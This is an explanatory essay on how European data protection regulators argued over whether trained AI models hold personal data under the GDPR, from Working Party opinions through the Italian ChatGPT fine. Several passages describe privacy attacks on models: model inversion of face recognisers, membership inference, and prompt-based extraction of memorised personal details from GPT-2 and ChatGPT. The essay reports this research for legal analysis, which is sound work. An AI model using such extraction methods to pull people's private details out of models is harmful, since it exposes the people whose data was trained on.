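# How regulators form positions on contested technical questions about AI: the dispute over whether models hold personal data

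## What was asked, and who had to answer

In 2023 and 2024, European data protection authorities, the public bodies that enforce privacy law, gave conflicting answers on whether an AI model still holds the personal data it was trained on. The Danish and Hamburg authorities said it does not, and others disagreed. On 4 September 2024 the Irish authority put the question to the European Data Protection Board (the EDPB, or "the Board"), in which the authorities of the European Economic Area agree on common readings of the law. The Board answered on 17 December in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), but national authorities, courts and researchers have kept returning to the question. The dispute is a useful case for studying how regulators take positions on unsettled technical questions about AI, because they had to answer while research on them was still under way.

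Someone might ask a chatbot when Anna Berg, a private person, was born, and get back a day, month and year. The date may have appeared on an old sports club page in the training data. The question is whether the model now contains that date or produced it anew.

In April 2024, the privacy organisation noyb brought a similar case to the Austrian authority, complaining that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure. Fortune (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way of doing so. It could block the date when a prompt included his name, but only by blocking all other information about him too.

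### How a model comes to state a birthday

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine the calculation, so that the actual next token would have received a little higher probability. Large models have billions of parameters, and the training software repeats this step an enormous number of times. The parameters stay fixed after training. To answer a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software around it picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

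Anna Berg's date of birth may still be in the model, even though training writes no row for her into a table and an engineer who opens the file will find only numbers. A span of eighty years contains about 29,000 possible dates of birth, so a blind guess would be right about once in 29,000 tries. If a model repeatedly gives the correct date with nothing in the prompt to help it, the information has to come from the parameters. A single confident answer is much weaker evidence, since models often give a plausible date for a name that wasn't in their training data. A wrong date is also ambiguous, because the model may have made it up or reproduced a mistake from a web page.

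Researchers use "memorisation" to mean the retention of specific training examples in a model's parameters, as opposed to the learning of general patterns such as the usual format of a date. Extraction is the recovery of training data from a model, by querying it or by examining its parameters. Two related attacks reveal less than a full copy. Membership inference works out whether a given record was in the training data, and model inversion reconstructs features of that data. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Request for an Opinion of the European Data Protection Board* cited both as known vulnerabilities. By then, researchers had also extracted personal details from working language models.

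It also matters whether one is talking about a model or an AI system. A model is the product of training, the parameters together with the rules for computing with them. An AI system is the usable product around it, with a chat window, filters and perhaps a web search. A chatbot that looks up Anna Berg's birthday online while answering may use a model that never held it. A filter can also keep the date off the screen while the parameters still encode it. OpenAI described this kind of blocking to Schrems, and anyone with a copy of the parameters could run the model without the filter. Much of the later argument depended on the difference between model and system. The Irish Data Protection Commission therefore defined "AI model" for the purposes of its request as the product of applying training mechanisms to a set of data, whether or not further training is to follow.

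### What the law counts as personal data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since 2018 and covers only personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if somebody can pick them out, directly or indirectly, by a name, a number, location data, an online identifier, or features of their physical, genetic, economic or social identity.

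Information that meets no part of this definition is anonymous and falls outside the law. The test for anonymity is in Recital 26, part of the preamble, which guides how the articles are read but is not itself a rule. Whoever applies the test must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) or anyone else to identify a person. Cost, time, the available technology and technological developments all count.

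The definition of personal data therefore has two parts: the information must relate to a person, and that person must be identifiable.

Sceptics doubt that a model's parameters "relate to" a person, because each parameter helps calculate many answers, about Anna Berg and about soup recipes alike, and nobody can point to one that concerns her. The usual reply is that information still relates to a person after it is encoded. A compressed file has no legible line about Berg either, but anyone who unpacks it can read her birthday. The EDPB took a similar view, that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it. The comparison with a compressed file is imperfect, because the file returns exactly or nearly what went in, while a model returns some of its training data, some of the time, mixed with made-up material.

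Even when an output contains a full name, identifiability is hard to judge because it depends on what it takes to extract the name and the date together. Typing a question takes little effort. If an attack needs a copy of the parameters, a specialist and weeks of computing, whether it is "reasonably likely" depends on who might try it and why. Because the test also takes account of the state of technology, a model could pass it one year and fail it the next even if its parameters stay the same.

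The authorities were arguing about two things. One was what models do: how much of their training data they keep, about whom, and how much effort it takes to extract it. The other was what the law counts as personal data, including whether a strong tendency to complete a name with a birthday is "information relating to" the person. Experiments can answer the first question, at least for a given model and attack, but not the second. If a test extracts the correct birthdays of three people in ten thousand, one lawyer will conclude that the model holds personal data, at least about those three. Another will accept the result but argue that the data came into existence only with the answer, so regulation should apply to the answer. The two disputes are hard to separate in practice because a claim like "the model stores only patterns" sounds like an engineering finding but is often used as a legal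 conclusion.

The EU is amending the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which could in principle have changed the legal half of the question. But member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition of personal data in their negotiating position, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Talks with the European Parliament are still to come.

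### What depends on the answer

The GDPR gives people the right to see the data that an organisation holds on them and to learn where it came from (Article 15). They can also have errors corrected (Article 16) and, under certain conditions, have the data erased (Article 17). If Anna Berg's birthday is in the model, these rights apply to the model, and the developer would have to find the date among billions of parameters, tell her about it, and correct or erase it on request. If the model holds nothing about her, her rights apply only to the training files, any chat logs and the model's output.

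The Schrems complaint shows how wide that gap is. OpenAI answered his access request with account information only and left out the training data, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. It responded to the complaint about accuracy by saying that factual accuracy in language models is still a subject of research. noyb considered this irrelevant and argued that a system that cannot produce accurate data about individuals should not produce data about them at all. Both positions have some merit. Changing one fact in a trained model without disturbing others is hard, but the GDPR has no general exemption for databases that are hard to correct.

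The answer also determines whether the GDPR applies to storing and distributing the model itself. The GDPR regulates "processing", which covers almost any operation on personal data, including storage. If a model holds personal data, then storing it on a server, copying it, selling it and offering it for download all count as processing. Each needs a legal basis, one of the grounds on which the GDPR permits processing. A developer that has published its model's parameters cannot recall the copies, so it could hardly honour a later request for erasure in all of them. An anonymous model raises none of these problems, and the GDPR would not restrict its circulation.

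Most organisations that use AI models did not train them. A bank might buy a model and build a customer service assistant on it, knowing little about where the training data came from. If the developer trained the model unlawfully and it retains personal data, the bank is processing those data too and has to answer for it. The EDPB expects a firm in this position to have checked, among other things, the source of the data and whether an authority or a court has already found an infringement. If the model really is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the developer's breach should not affect the lawfulness of later use. Developers therefore have a reason to claim anonymity, but the EDPB added that merely asserting it is not enough.

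An authority that finds a model's training unlawful can act whether or not the model holds personal data. It can impose a fine, temporarily restrict processing, or order the developer to erase part or all of the dataset or, as a last resort, the model itself. The measure must be proportionate, and the factors the EDPB lists include the risk to individuals, the gravity of the breach, the volume of personal data, and technical and financial feasibility. Retraining may be enough to remedy the breach. If the model does hold personal data, the authority can also order those data erased, even if nobody has requested it. Because one person's data cannot easily be removed from a model's parameters, such an order could in practice mean retraining or deleting the model. National law can add further restrictions. In Italy, for example, nobody may use data processed in breach of the data protection rules.

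### The authorities and the Board

Each EU country has at least one supervisory authority, an independent body that investigates complaints and can impose the measures just described. Germany has a federal authority and state authorities, including Hamburg's data protection commissioner. The Board consists of the head of one authority from each member state and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. The European Commission attends without a vote. Under Article 68 of the GDPR, a country with several authorities appoints a joint representative, so Hamburg has no seat of its own.

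When a company operates across borders, the GDPR gives one authority the lead, usually the one in the country of the company's main European establishment. This is why complaints about Facebook and WhatsApp from other countries went to the Irish authority in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (General Court of the European Union, 2025). Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok also have their European headquarters in Ireland (heise online, *EU court backs EU data protectors over Irish regulator*), and critics have long called the Irish authority a bottleneck.

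A lead authority sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the lead authority rejects an objection, the Board settles the point with a binding decision. In the same 2025 case, the court confirmed that the Board may use such a decision to tell the Irish authority to widen an investigation.

When the Irish Data Protection Commission wrote its request, it had complaints about the training of AI models from people in Ireland and, by referral, from across the European Economic Area. It also understood that other authorities had already taken differing positions. If it had decided the complaints on its own reading, it could have expected objections from authorities that read the law differently.

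The first question to the Board was whether a model trained on personal data falls "in all cases" outside the definition of personal data. If so, the Board was to say at what stage personal data are no longer processed. If not, it was to say in what circumstances a model might meet the definition. Either way, it was to explain how a controller can prove that its model processes no personal data. Further questions concerned the legal basis for training and using models, and the effect of unlawful training on later use. Because the first question covered all cases, a single model that holds personal data is enough for a "no", and that answer leaves open how common such models are.

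### What an opinion of the Board is worth

The Irish authority used Article 64(2) of the GDPR, which allows any authority, the Board's Chair or the Commission to ask for an opinion on a matter of general application or one with effects in more than one member state. Companies and individuals cannot request an opinion, but regional authorities can. Hamburg, with the Norwegian and Dutch authorities, requested the Board's April 2024 opinion on "consent or pay", the practice of offering users a choice between tracking and a fee. In internal guidance on the procedure, the EDPB (2025) explains that a request may concern the legal issue underlying a case but not the outcome of the case. The Board may also refuse a question it has already answered.

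The Board adopts such an opinion by simple majority within eight weeks of receiving a complete file, and the Chair can add six more if the subject is complex. Even fourteen weeks is a short time for a question on which laboratories were still publishing research. The opinion on AI models dealt with four questions in 35 pages. In guidance revised a year later, the Board now advises authorities to ask one focused question that can be answered in two to fifteen pages, and to hold any public consultation before the eight weeks begin.

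How far the Board's opinions bind anyone is disputed. In Opinion 28/2024 the Board wrote that authorities should take "utmost account" of it. Four months later the EU's lower court, the General Court, dismissed Meta's action to annul the Board's opinion on "consent or pay". In *Ordonnance du Tribunal (dixième chambre)* (2025), the court held that the duty of "utmost account" in Article 64 attaches only to opinions on certain draft decisions that authorities must submit to the Board under paragraph 1. An opinion on a general question has no special authority, though national authorities must still take it into consideration. In the English wording quoted by MLex's *Meta’s appeal against EU privacy watchdogs’ ‘consent or pay’ opinion rejected* (2025), it "does not produce binding legal effects vis-à-vis third parties". Meta appealed that July, complaining of contradictory and insufficient reasoning,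 according to MLex's *Meta’s appeal over ‘consent or pay’ rejection published by top EU Court* (2025).

A second step, however, gives the opinions more force than the order might suggest. Under Article 65(1)(c), when an authority does not follow an opinion issued under Article 64, another authority concerned or the Commission can bring the matter back to the Board, which then adopts a binding decision. That takes a two-thirds majority within one month, or two months if the subject is complex. If the Board misses the deadline, a simple majority is enough in the following two weeks, and the Chair breaks a tie. The provision does not specify which Article 64 opinions it covers, and the Board reads it as including answers to general questions. The General Court of the European Union did not reject that reading. It noted that guidance in an opinion could become compulsory for authorities only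 through a later binding decision, and that a concrete case might lead the Board to reconsider.

An authority can therefore lawfully take its own position on AI models, but the other authorities may outvote it. The difference between an opinion and a binding decision is sharper for companies. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in February 2026 that WhatsApp could challenge a binding decision of the Board directly, as De Bandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges* reports. Under the order in Meta's case, a developer that objects to an opinion has to wait until an authority or a court applies it, and then contest that decision.

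## 2007 to 2023: the law of anonymity and the first attacks on models

The authorities that disagreed about AI models had all learned the law from the same few texts. The Article 29 Working Party, the Board's predecessor, wrote the most detailed of these. National authorities used the Working Party to give joint advice on the 1995 Data Protection Directive. The GDPR replaced the Directive in 2018 but largely kept its definition of personal data, so lawyers kept using the advice.

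### A wide definition

Disagreement between countries had prompted this advice too. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007) begins from "some uncertainty and some diversity in practice among Member States". In Britain, for example, lawyers widely believed the Court of Appeal had narrowed the concept in the Durant case, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the national authority, had written guidance to match. In *Determining what is personal data* (2012), the ICO explained that it had needed to replace that guidance and that it considered the new text consistent with the Working Party's opinion.

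According to the Working Party, information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its result, and any one of these is enough. Content covers information about the person, such as a patient's medical test result. Purpose covers information that somebody uses, or is likely to use, to evaluate a person or influence how others treat them. Result covers information whose use is likely to affect a person's rights or interests, even slightly. A taxi company that tracks its cars by satellite to send the nearest one to a customer is collecting data about cars. But the same data show whether a driver is speeding or resting, so they may also relate to the driver.

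Several remarks in the opinion bear on AI models, though it was written about other things. Information can be personal data without being true, so a wrong birthday that a chatbot gives for Anna Berg may count as much as the right one. Personal data can also be stored in binary code and outside any structured database. On the other hand, the Working Party regarded a blood sample as a source of biometric data rather than as biometric data itself, and thought the collection of personal data starts when somebody extracts them from the sample. A developer could argue that a model, too, is only a source of personal data, which are extracted when it answers. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model, unlike blood, is made using personal data.

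The Working Party wrote that a "mere hypothetical possibility" of picking someone out is not enough to make that person identifiable. It considered the cost of identification, what the controller stands to gain, what is at stake for the individuals, and the risk of leaks and technical failures. A controller that plans to keep data for ten years has to consider methods of identification that may exist in the ninth year. The opinion also covers controllers that cannot tell which of their data are identifiable. An internet provider usually doesn't know which addresses belong to anonymous customers of an internet café, so it must treat all the addresses as personal data "to be on the safe side". A developer that cannot tell whose details its model has memorised is in much the same position.

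The Working Party warned against stretching the law to cover situations it was not designed for. Still, it preferred a wide definition of personal data, with flexibility in how authorities apply the rules, to a narrow one. This approach works well when the rules can be applied flexibly, but less well for a model from which the developer cannot erase one person's data.

### Breyer and Nowak

The Court of Justice did not follow the Working Party at first. In *YS and others* (2014), it held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself the applicant's personal data. Korff (2014), a professor of international law, complained that the court had seriously limited the concept of personal data and contradicted the 2007 opinion.

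Two later judgments widened it again. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, had sued the German state because its websites stored visitors' internet addresses. The state could not tell from an address who the visitor was, but the visitor's internet provider could. In *Breyer* (2016), the court held that the addresses could still be personal data for the website operator if it had legal means of getting the missing information from the provider. No single party therefore had to hold all the information needed for identification. But the court also held that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort.

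*Nowak* (2017) concerned the words "any information". Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Irish authority had rejected his complaint. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data. It interpreted "any information" to include opinions as well as facts, however trivial, and accepted that information can relate to a person by its content, purpose or effect.

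By the end of 2017, the law was broad on what information can relate to a person and more cautious on who is identifiable. *Breyer* also left room for the relative approach, the view that the same information can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another.

### Tests made for tables

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014) gave the authorities guidance on when data become anonymous. It assesses each technique against three risks, which can be illustrated with a hospital's table that has a row for each patient and columns for age, postcode and diagnosis. Singling out means isolating one patient's row, even without learning the name. Linkability means matching two records about the same person, such as the hospital's row and an insurer's. Inference means deducing one value from others with significant probability, such as the diagnosis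 from the age and postcode.

The Working Party drew these risks from real failures. Netflix had published more than 100 million film ratings by almost 500,000 users, after removing their identities and slightly altering the ratings. Researchers then found that eight ratings with their dates were enough to pick out 99% of user records, even if the dates were off by up to 14 days. Because such methods keep improving, the Working Party told controllers to reassess the risk regularly.

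The opinion is hard to apply to a model because it is written in terms of datasets, which it defines as collections of records, each relating to one person and holding a set of values. A model's parameters contain no such records, so there is no row to isolate or match, and the model passes the tests for singling out and linking almost automatically. It fails the test for inference just as easily, because people build models to deduce one value from others. A model that predicts heart disease from age, weight and blood pressure will do so for anyone, including people whose data the developer never had. Neither result shows whether the model has retained anything about a particular patient.

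The opinion's rule on original data is just as hard to transfer. If a company removes the names from records of individual journeys but keeps the raw data, the Working Party considered the stripped records personal data for everyone who receives them. If it deletes the raw data and publishes only that Mondays are busier than Tuesdays on a certain route, the result is anonymous. A model resembles the travel statistic, because each parameter draws on many people's data. But if the model can also recite somebody's telephone number, it resembles the stripped records too. (The Working Party's position was not entirely stable either. In 2007 it had accepted that a company receiving coded patient data might not be processing personal data, if its arrangements ruled out re-identification.)

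This was still the available guidance when the Irish authority made its request. In October 2024, new guidelines on anonymisation were only an item in the EDPB's work programme, and the test was rewritten later. Meanwhile, computer scientists had begun to measure what information models reveal.

### Faces, shoppers and hospital patients

In 2014, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues showed that an attacker could use a model for choosing doses of the blood thinner warfarin to help infer a patient's genetic markers. The attacker also needed the patient's dose and some facts about the patient. It was debatable whether this breached privacy, because the link between genes and dosage holds for all patients, so the model would allow the same guess about people who were not in the training data.

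A second set of experiments partly answered that objection. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked two models trained on lifestyle surveys and several that recognised faces. The survey models came from BigML, a service on which customers could publish models for others to download. The attacks on these models tried to infer a respondent's answer to an intimate question, such as whether they had cheated on their partner, from their other answers. In one test, the 2014 method would wrongly conclude almost 60% of the time that a person had watched pornography in the past year. An improved method used the number of survey respondents behind each prediction, which BigML published with the model. It produced no false positives for people in the training data but was much less precise for everyone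 else, so the models had revealed something about the respondents in particular.

In the face experiment, the attacker had only a person's name and access to a model that returned names with confidence scores. The researchers used the scores to reconstruct a picture of the person, then showed it to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to find the person in a line-up. For the simplest of three models, the workers were right more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled workers were right close to 95% of the time. They did worse with the other two models, but still far better than chance. A reconstruction took as little as 1.4 seconds, or 10 to 20 minutes for more complex models. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) later improved the identification of reconstructed faces by about 75% over earlier work.

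These conditions favoured the attacker. The face models had one category for each named person, so their design linked names to faces. Fredrikson and colleagues also found that rounding the confidence scores made the attack far less effective, though they had not tested whether an attacker could adapt. The attack produced a likeness, not a photograph from the training data. In law that difference may not matter much, since a recognisable face with a name attached is information about an identifiable person. But it makes it harder to say that the photograph was "in" the model.

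In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) asked a narrower question with a definite answer, whether a given record was in the training data. They deliberately set aside what a model reveals about a whole population and measured only what it reveals about the people it was trained on. The Working Party's inference test would need a similar distinction to make sense for a model.

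Their method relies on models often behaving differently on records they were trained on. The researchers trained substitute models on similar data, so that they knew which records each had been trained on, and then trained another model to recognise the difference in behaviour. They tested it on equal numbers of records from inside and outside the training data, so guessing would be right half the time. The targets included models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had built from 10,000 shopping histories to sort customers into 100 types. For the median type, 94% of the records that the attack assigned to the Google model's training data belonged there. For Amazon's model, in its default setting, the figure was 74%.

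The researchers repeated the test on a Google model trained on Texas hospital stays to predict a patient's main procedure. When the attack identified a record as training data, it was right more than 70% of the time for half of the 100 procedures, and more than 85% of the time for over 20 of them. Membership in the training data can itself be sensitive. If a developer trained a model only on records of people with a certain disease, someone who learns that Anna Berg's record was among them also learns that she has the disease. But the attacker must already have all or most of her record, and learns only that one further fact.

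Overfitting explained part of the leak. An overfitted model has learned the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Google's shopping model classified 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 65.6% of others. Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because Amazon's model had a wider gap, 94.1% against 46.8%, and leaked less. The measurements of the leak may also have been too low. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), work from 2022 showed that this type of attack substantially underestimates the leak from any model that memorises.

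### Models as personal data

Lawyers had mostly treated trained models as intellectual property until 2018, when Veale, Binns and Edwards argued in *Algorithms that remember* that some might also be personal data.

They started from pseudonymised data, records in which a code replaces the name while somebody keeps the key separately. The GDPR treats such records as personal data. They argued that a model open to inversion is similar, because the model corresponds to the coded records and what an attacker already knows about the people in it corresponds to the key. If one company has both, they argued, the model should count as personal data. If different parties hold them, *Breyer* supports the same conclusion, because the information needed for identification can be spread over several holders. For membership inference, they relied on *Nowak* to argue that somebody's presence in a training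 set is information about them, however mundane.

Veale and colleagues claimed only that a model is personal data if an attack on it works. Purtova (2018), in *The law of everything*, had warned more broadly that the wide definition of personal data could soon cover all information. In a city full of sensors, even the weather might qualify if it fed into profiles of residents. One could extend that reasoning to any model that affects people. The weak point in Veale and colleagues' argument is the comparison with a key, because a key returns the exact record, while inversion returns an estimate. Shokri and colleagues had pointed out that inversion does not produce an actual training record.

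Veale and colleagues then considered what this would mean for people's rights. A right of access was unlikely to entitle anyone to a copy of the model, since that could expose other people whose data it held. The duty to disclose where data came from and who receives it looked more useful. A company that acquired a model would often be unable to contact the people in the training data, and might then have to publish the model's origin. Outsiders could use such notices to trace the trade in models.

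Erasure was hardly practical, because retraining was expensive and methods for altering a finished model were still largely experimental. Removing one person's data would also change little in what the model had learned, so the authors thought the right to erasure would be more useful if many people exercised it together. Using a model draws on everybody's data at once, so a single person exercising the right to object might in theory block its use for all purposes, which the authors considered disproportionate.

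A developer who handed over a vulnerable model without a legal basis could be responsible for a data breach if somebody later inverted it. The main defence discussed was differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result barely depends on whether any one person's data were included. It offers a mathematical guarantee, but it was costly to use, and it protects unusual people poorly unless the noise is heavy enough to make the results useless.

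The three authors were not campaigning for this outcome, and called the idea "far from advisable as a foundation for future algorithmic governance". They knew of no attack outside research, and they thought it arbitrary that people's rights should depend on a security flaw. A model that profiles people harmfully may resist every attack, in which case these rights would not apply to it. An individual or an authority would also find it difficult to prove a leak, because someone else may hold the additional data needed for an attack.

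### The British guidance

Reuben Binns, one of the three authors, became a research fellow at the ICO. In 2019 the ICO published a series of articles on how it might audit AI systems, including articles on privacy attacks on models and the rights of people whose data might be inside them. In July 2020 it turned this work into its *Guidance on AI and data protection*, apparently the first detailed advice from a data protection authority on personal data in models.

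The ICO distinguished between models that contain personal data by design and models that contain them by accident. Some machine learning methods keep some of the training examples in the finished model. A support vector machine, for instance, draws the boundary between two categories using the examples closest to it, and needs those examples to make predictions. If they are records about people, anyone with the model has the records. The developer can look them up when somebody asks for access, but may have to retrain the model to correct or erase them.

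Other models contain no such examples but may still reveal personal data under attack. The ICO accepted that people might find it difficult or impossible to exercise their rights in these cases. The developer might be unable to tell whether a request had any basis unless the person could show that their data could be inferred from the model. The ICO therefore told developers to check regularly, against the state of the art, whether anyone could infer personal data from their models.

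This practical answer avoided a single ruling on all models. It also put much of the burden on the individual in the accidental cases, which would include large language models. Britain had left the EU in January 2020, so the ICO had no seat on the Board when the same question came up there in 2024.

### Names and telephone numbers from language models

Many researchers assumed at the time that large language models were safe from such attacks, because models trained on so much text hardly overfitted. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, did only about 10% better on its training text than on new text.

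Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that the average was misleading. They had the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, generate 600,000 passages. They used several statistical measures to select 1,800 that looked memorised, searched for these online, and asked OpenAI to check them against the training data. They found that 604 of the 1,800 contained text from the training data.

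Most of the recovered text was harmless, such as news headlines, licences and error logs. But 46 passages named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of which belonged to private individuals. One gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, telephone number and fax number. The researchers also recovered the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in a single training document. They examined very few of the 600,000 passages by hand, so the resulting rate of 0.1% is a minimum.

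To separate memorisation from ordinary learning, Carlini and colleagues counted how many training documents contained a memorised text. A model must retain the spelling of common words, which occur in many documents, but it need not retain a telephone number found in only one or two. Models memorised more when a text was repeated within a document and when the models were larger. In a test with web links that recurred within one document, the largest model produced every link that occurred at least 33 times. A version with roughly a quarter of the parameters produced about half of the links. The smallest produced none, and only one when the researchers supplied part of the link.

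Some output mixed fact with invention. In one passage, GPT-2 described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but attributed it to someone who had died in a nightclub shooting in 2016. Some of the recovered text had since disappeared from its original web pages, so the model had become one of the few places to find it. The researchers chose GPT-2 partly to avoid exposing secrets, since OpenAI had trained it on public pages. Under the GDPR, however, published information can still be personal data.

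These results also simplified the legal argument of 2018. Inversion had required an attacker to already know something about the person. GPT-2 output the name and address together, in the original wording, so no separate key was needed.

Chatbots then seemed to solve the problem, because developers tune them to converse and they rarely continue a text from their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first tried existing extraction methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. Only 0.02% of its output belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens, compared with 0.16% to 1.4% for nine models with public parameters and training data.

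The researchers then found a type of prompt that made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style and sometimes reproduce training text. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Because OpenAI kept its training data secret, they compared the output with nine terabytes of text from the web and counted only exact matches. When they searched online by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150, more than twice as many as the automatic comparison had found.

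To estimate how much of this was personal, the researchers checked 15,000 of the outputs for names, addresses, telephone numbers, birthdays and similar details. They found memorised personal details in 16.9% of those outputs. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal details, 85.8% contained real ones. These rates apply to text produced under attack, and an ordinary user would have seen far less. The $200 excludes the expertise needed to find the method, but once it was known, anyone could have repeated the attack at that price. That matters more for the GDPR's test of cost and effort than the total number of passages.

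Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method worked on none of the other commercial models they tried, so the 2023 figures describe one model at one time. Later papers such as *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) also measure memorised personal data.

The researchers also gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages that they knew it had memorised. It continued them correctly in only 3.5% of cases, while a closely related model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation did so in 75%. An authority that tested only the chatbot in the ordinary way would have found little, although the text was still in the parameters.

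## March 2023 to June 2024: ChatGPT and the first official answers

The authorities first faced the question because of a software bug. On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed paying customers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit cards. The Italian authority learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation, which soon covered the whole service.

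### The Italian ban

On 30 March, the authority's president issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later closed the case, the authority had four concerns: OpenAI had not properly told people that it was using their data, it had no legal basis for training on that data, some of what ChatGPT stated about people was false, and nothing stopped children under 13 from signing up, although OpenAI's own terms excluded them.

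The authority suspended the order on 11 April, subject to nine conditions. Most required things any website could provide, such as a clear privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of one's data, an age check and a publicity campaign. OpenAI also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data. It could instead rely on consent or on "legitimate interests", which permits an organisation to process data for its own aims unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh them.

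The third condition came closest to addressing what a model holds. OpenAI had to let people correct false information about themselves in ChatGPT's answers or, if correction was technically impossible, have their data erased. This is an odd fallback for a language model, because removing a fact from the parameters is no easier than changing it. The condition makes more sense if it refers to training files and answers, but the authority did not specify where the data should be erased from.

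OpenAI replied that it was still researching how to make corrections. It later explained that it tried to correct errors through further training and, where that failed, kept the person's information out of the model's answers. It did not dispute that the model had been trained on personal data. More than 99% of the text used in the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. OpenAI said it could not exclude all personal information in advance, because the model needed some of it to learn how language works and to answer questions.

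At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI argued that the model does not rely on a database but consists of strings of numbers and codes that tend to link a word to the most probable next one. It also argued that data should count as "smaterializzato" (dematerialised) once OpenAI has converted them into tokens for training.

The first part of this argument fairly describes a language model, but the second is weak. Tokenisation replaces each piece of text with a number from a fixed list, and anyone with the list can turn the numbers back into text. If Anna Berg's birthday disappears, it does so later, when training blends it with everything else the model learns. Whether it disappears depends on how much the model memorises. The researchers described in the previous section had measured this, but OpenAI did not address it in its argument.

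OpenAI also told the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali that it handled erasure requests by stopping ChatGPT from giving out the data and filtering the data from the training of future models. Neither step changes the existing model's parameters, so any personal data in those parameters would have stayed there.

### A fine that did not last

The authority fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December, three days after the Board had adopted its opinion on AI models. The largest part, €9 million, was for three linked failings: OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT, it had informed people poorly, and it had not checked users' ages. Another €5.68 million was for running the publicity campaign without the authority's agreement and on too small a scale. The remaining €320,000 was for reporting the March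 2023 bug to the Irish authority but not the Italian one. OpenAI also had to run a new six-month information campaign.

None of this required the authority to decide whether the model held personal data, and it did not decide. The closest charge, inaccuracy, concerned ChatGPT's answers rather than the model itself. The authority called the legal question "far from resolved" and passed it to the Irish regulator. It also left the Irish regulator to decide whether legitimate interests could justify the training.

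One passage suggests how the authority might have approached the model. OpenAI's privacy policy had treated "anonymous" and "de-identified" information as much the same. The authority objected that de-identified information can be traced back to a person, while anonymous information never can. OpenAI replied that it had meant its "aggregated and de-identified" information to count as personal, because the legal threshold for anonymity is so high. The exchange was about data from ChatGPT's users, but a model that can output a private person's telephone number would be unlikely to meet the authority's standard for anonymity either.

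The fine failed on jurisdiction. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act on its own territory. On 15 February 2024 its Irish subsidiary was recognised as its European establishment, which made the Irish authority the lead authority. The Italian authority accepted that Ireland should deal with continuing infringements but kept jurisdiction over those it considered complete before that date.

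The Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected this division and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It held that the authority should have handed over the pending case in February 2024, as other authorities had done with theirs. If jurisdiction depended on whether an infringement was complete or continuing, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew whether the authority was entitled to act. The court did not consider OpenAI's other objections. It had suspended the fine a year earlier, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

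The Tribunale di Roma based its main argument on an opinion the Board gave in 2019 under Article 64, at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. The opinion addressed what happens when a company's main establishment changes during a case. The court described it as soft law but also as an authoritative guide for courts and authorities. Although the opinion was not binding, it helped to overturn a €15 million fine, which suggests that the Board's later opinion on AI models also carries practical weight.

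The title of the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the result as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". The annulment does not mean that OpenAI had complied with the law, as the legal scholars Christakis and Monga pointed out after the court released its reasons (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, 2026).

### A taskforce for ChatGPT

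The Italian ban had also shown that authorities could reach different conclusions about ChatGPT, since several were investigating it and there was no lead authority. The Board set up a taskforce on 13 April 2023, two days after the Italian authority set its conditions.

The Board refined the taskforce's mandate in January 2024. According to the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), members were to share information about their dealings with OpenAI, coordinate their public statements, and quickly list the issues that needed a common approach. The taskforce could not decide cases. By the time it reported on 23 May 2024, OpenAI had its Irish establishment, so the original reason for the taskforce applied mainly to older processing.

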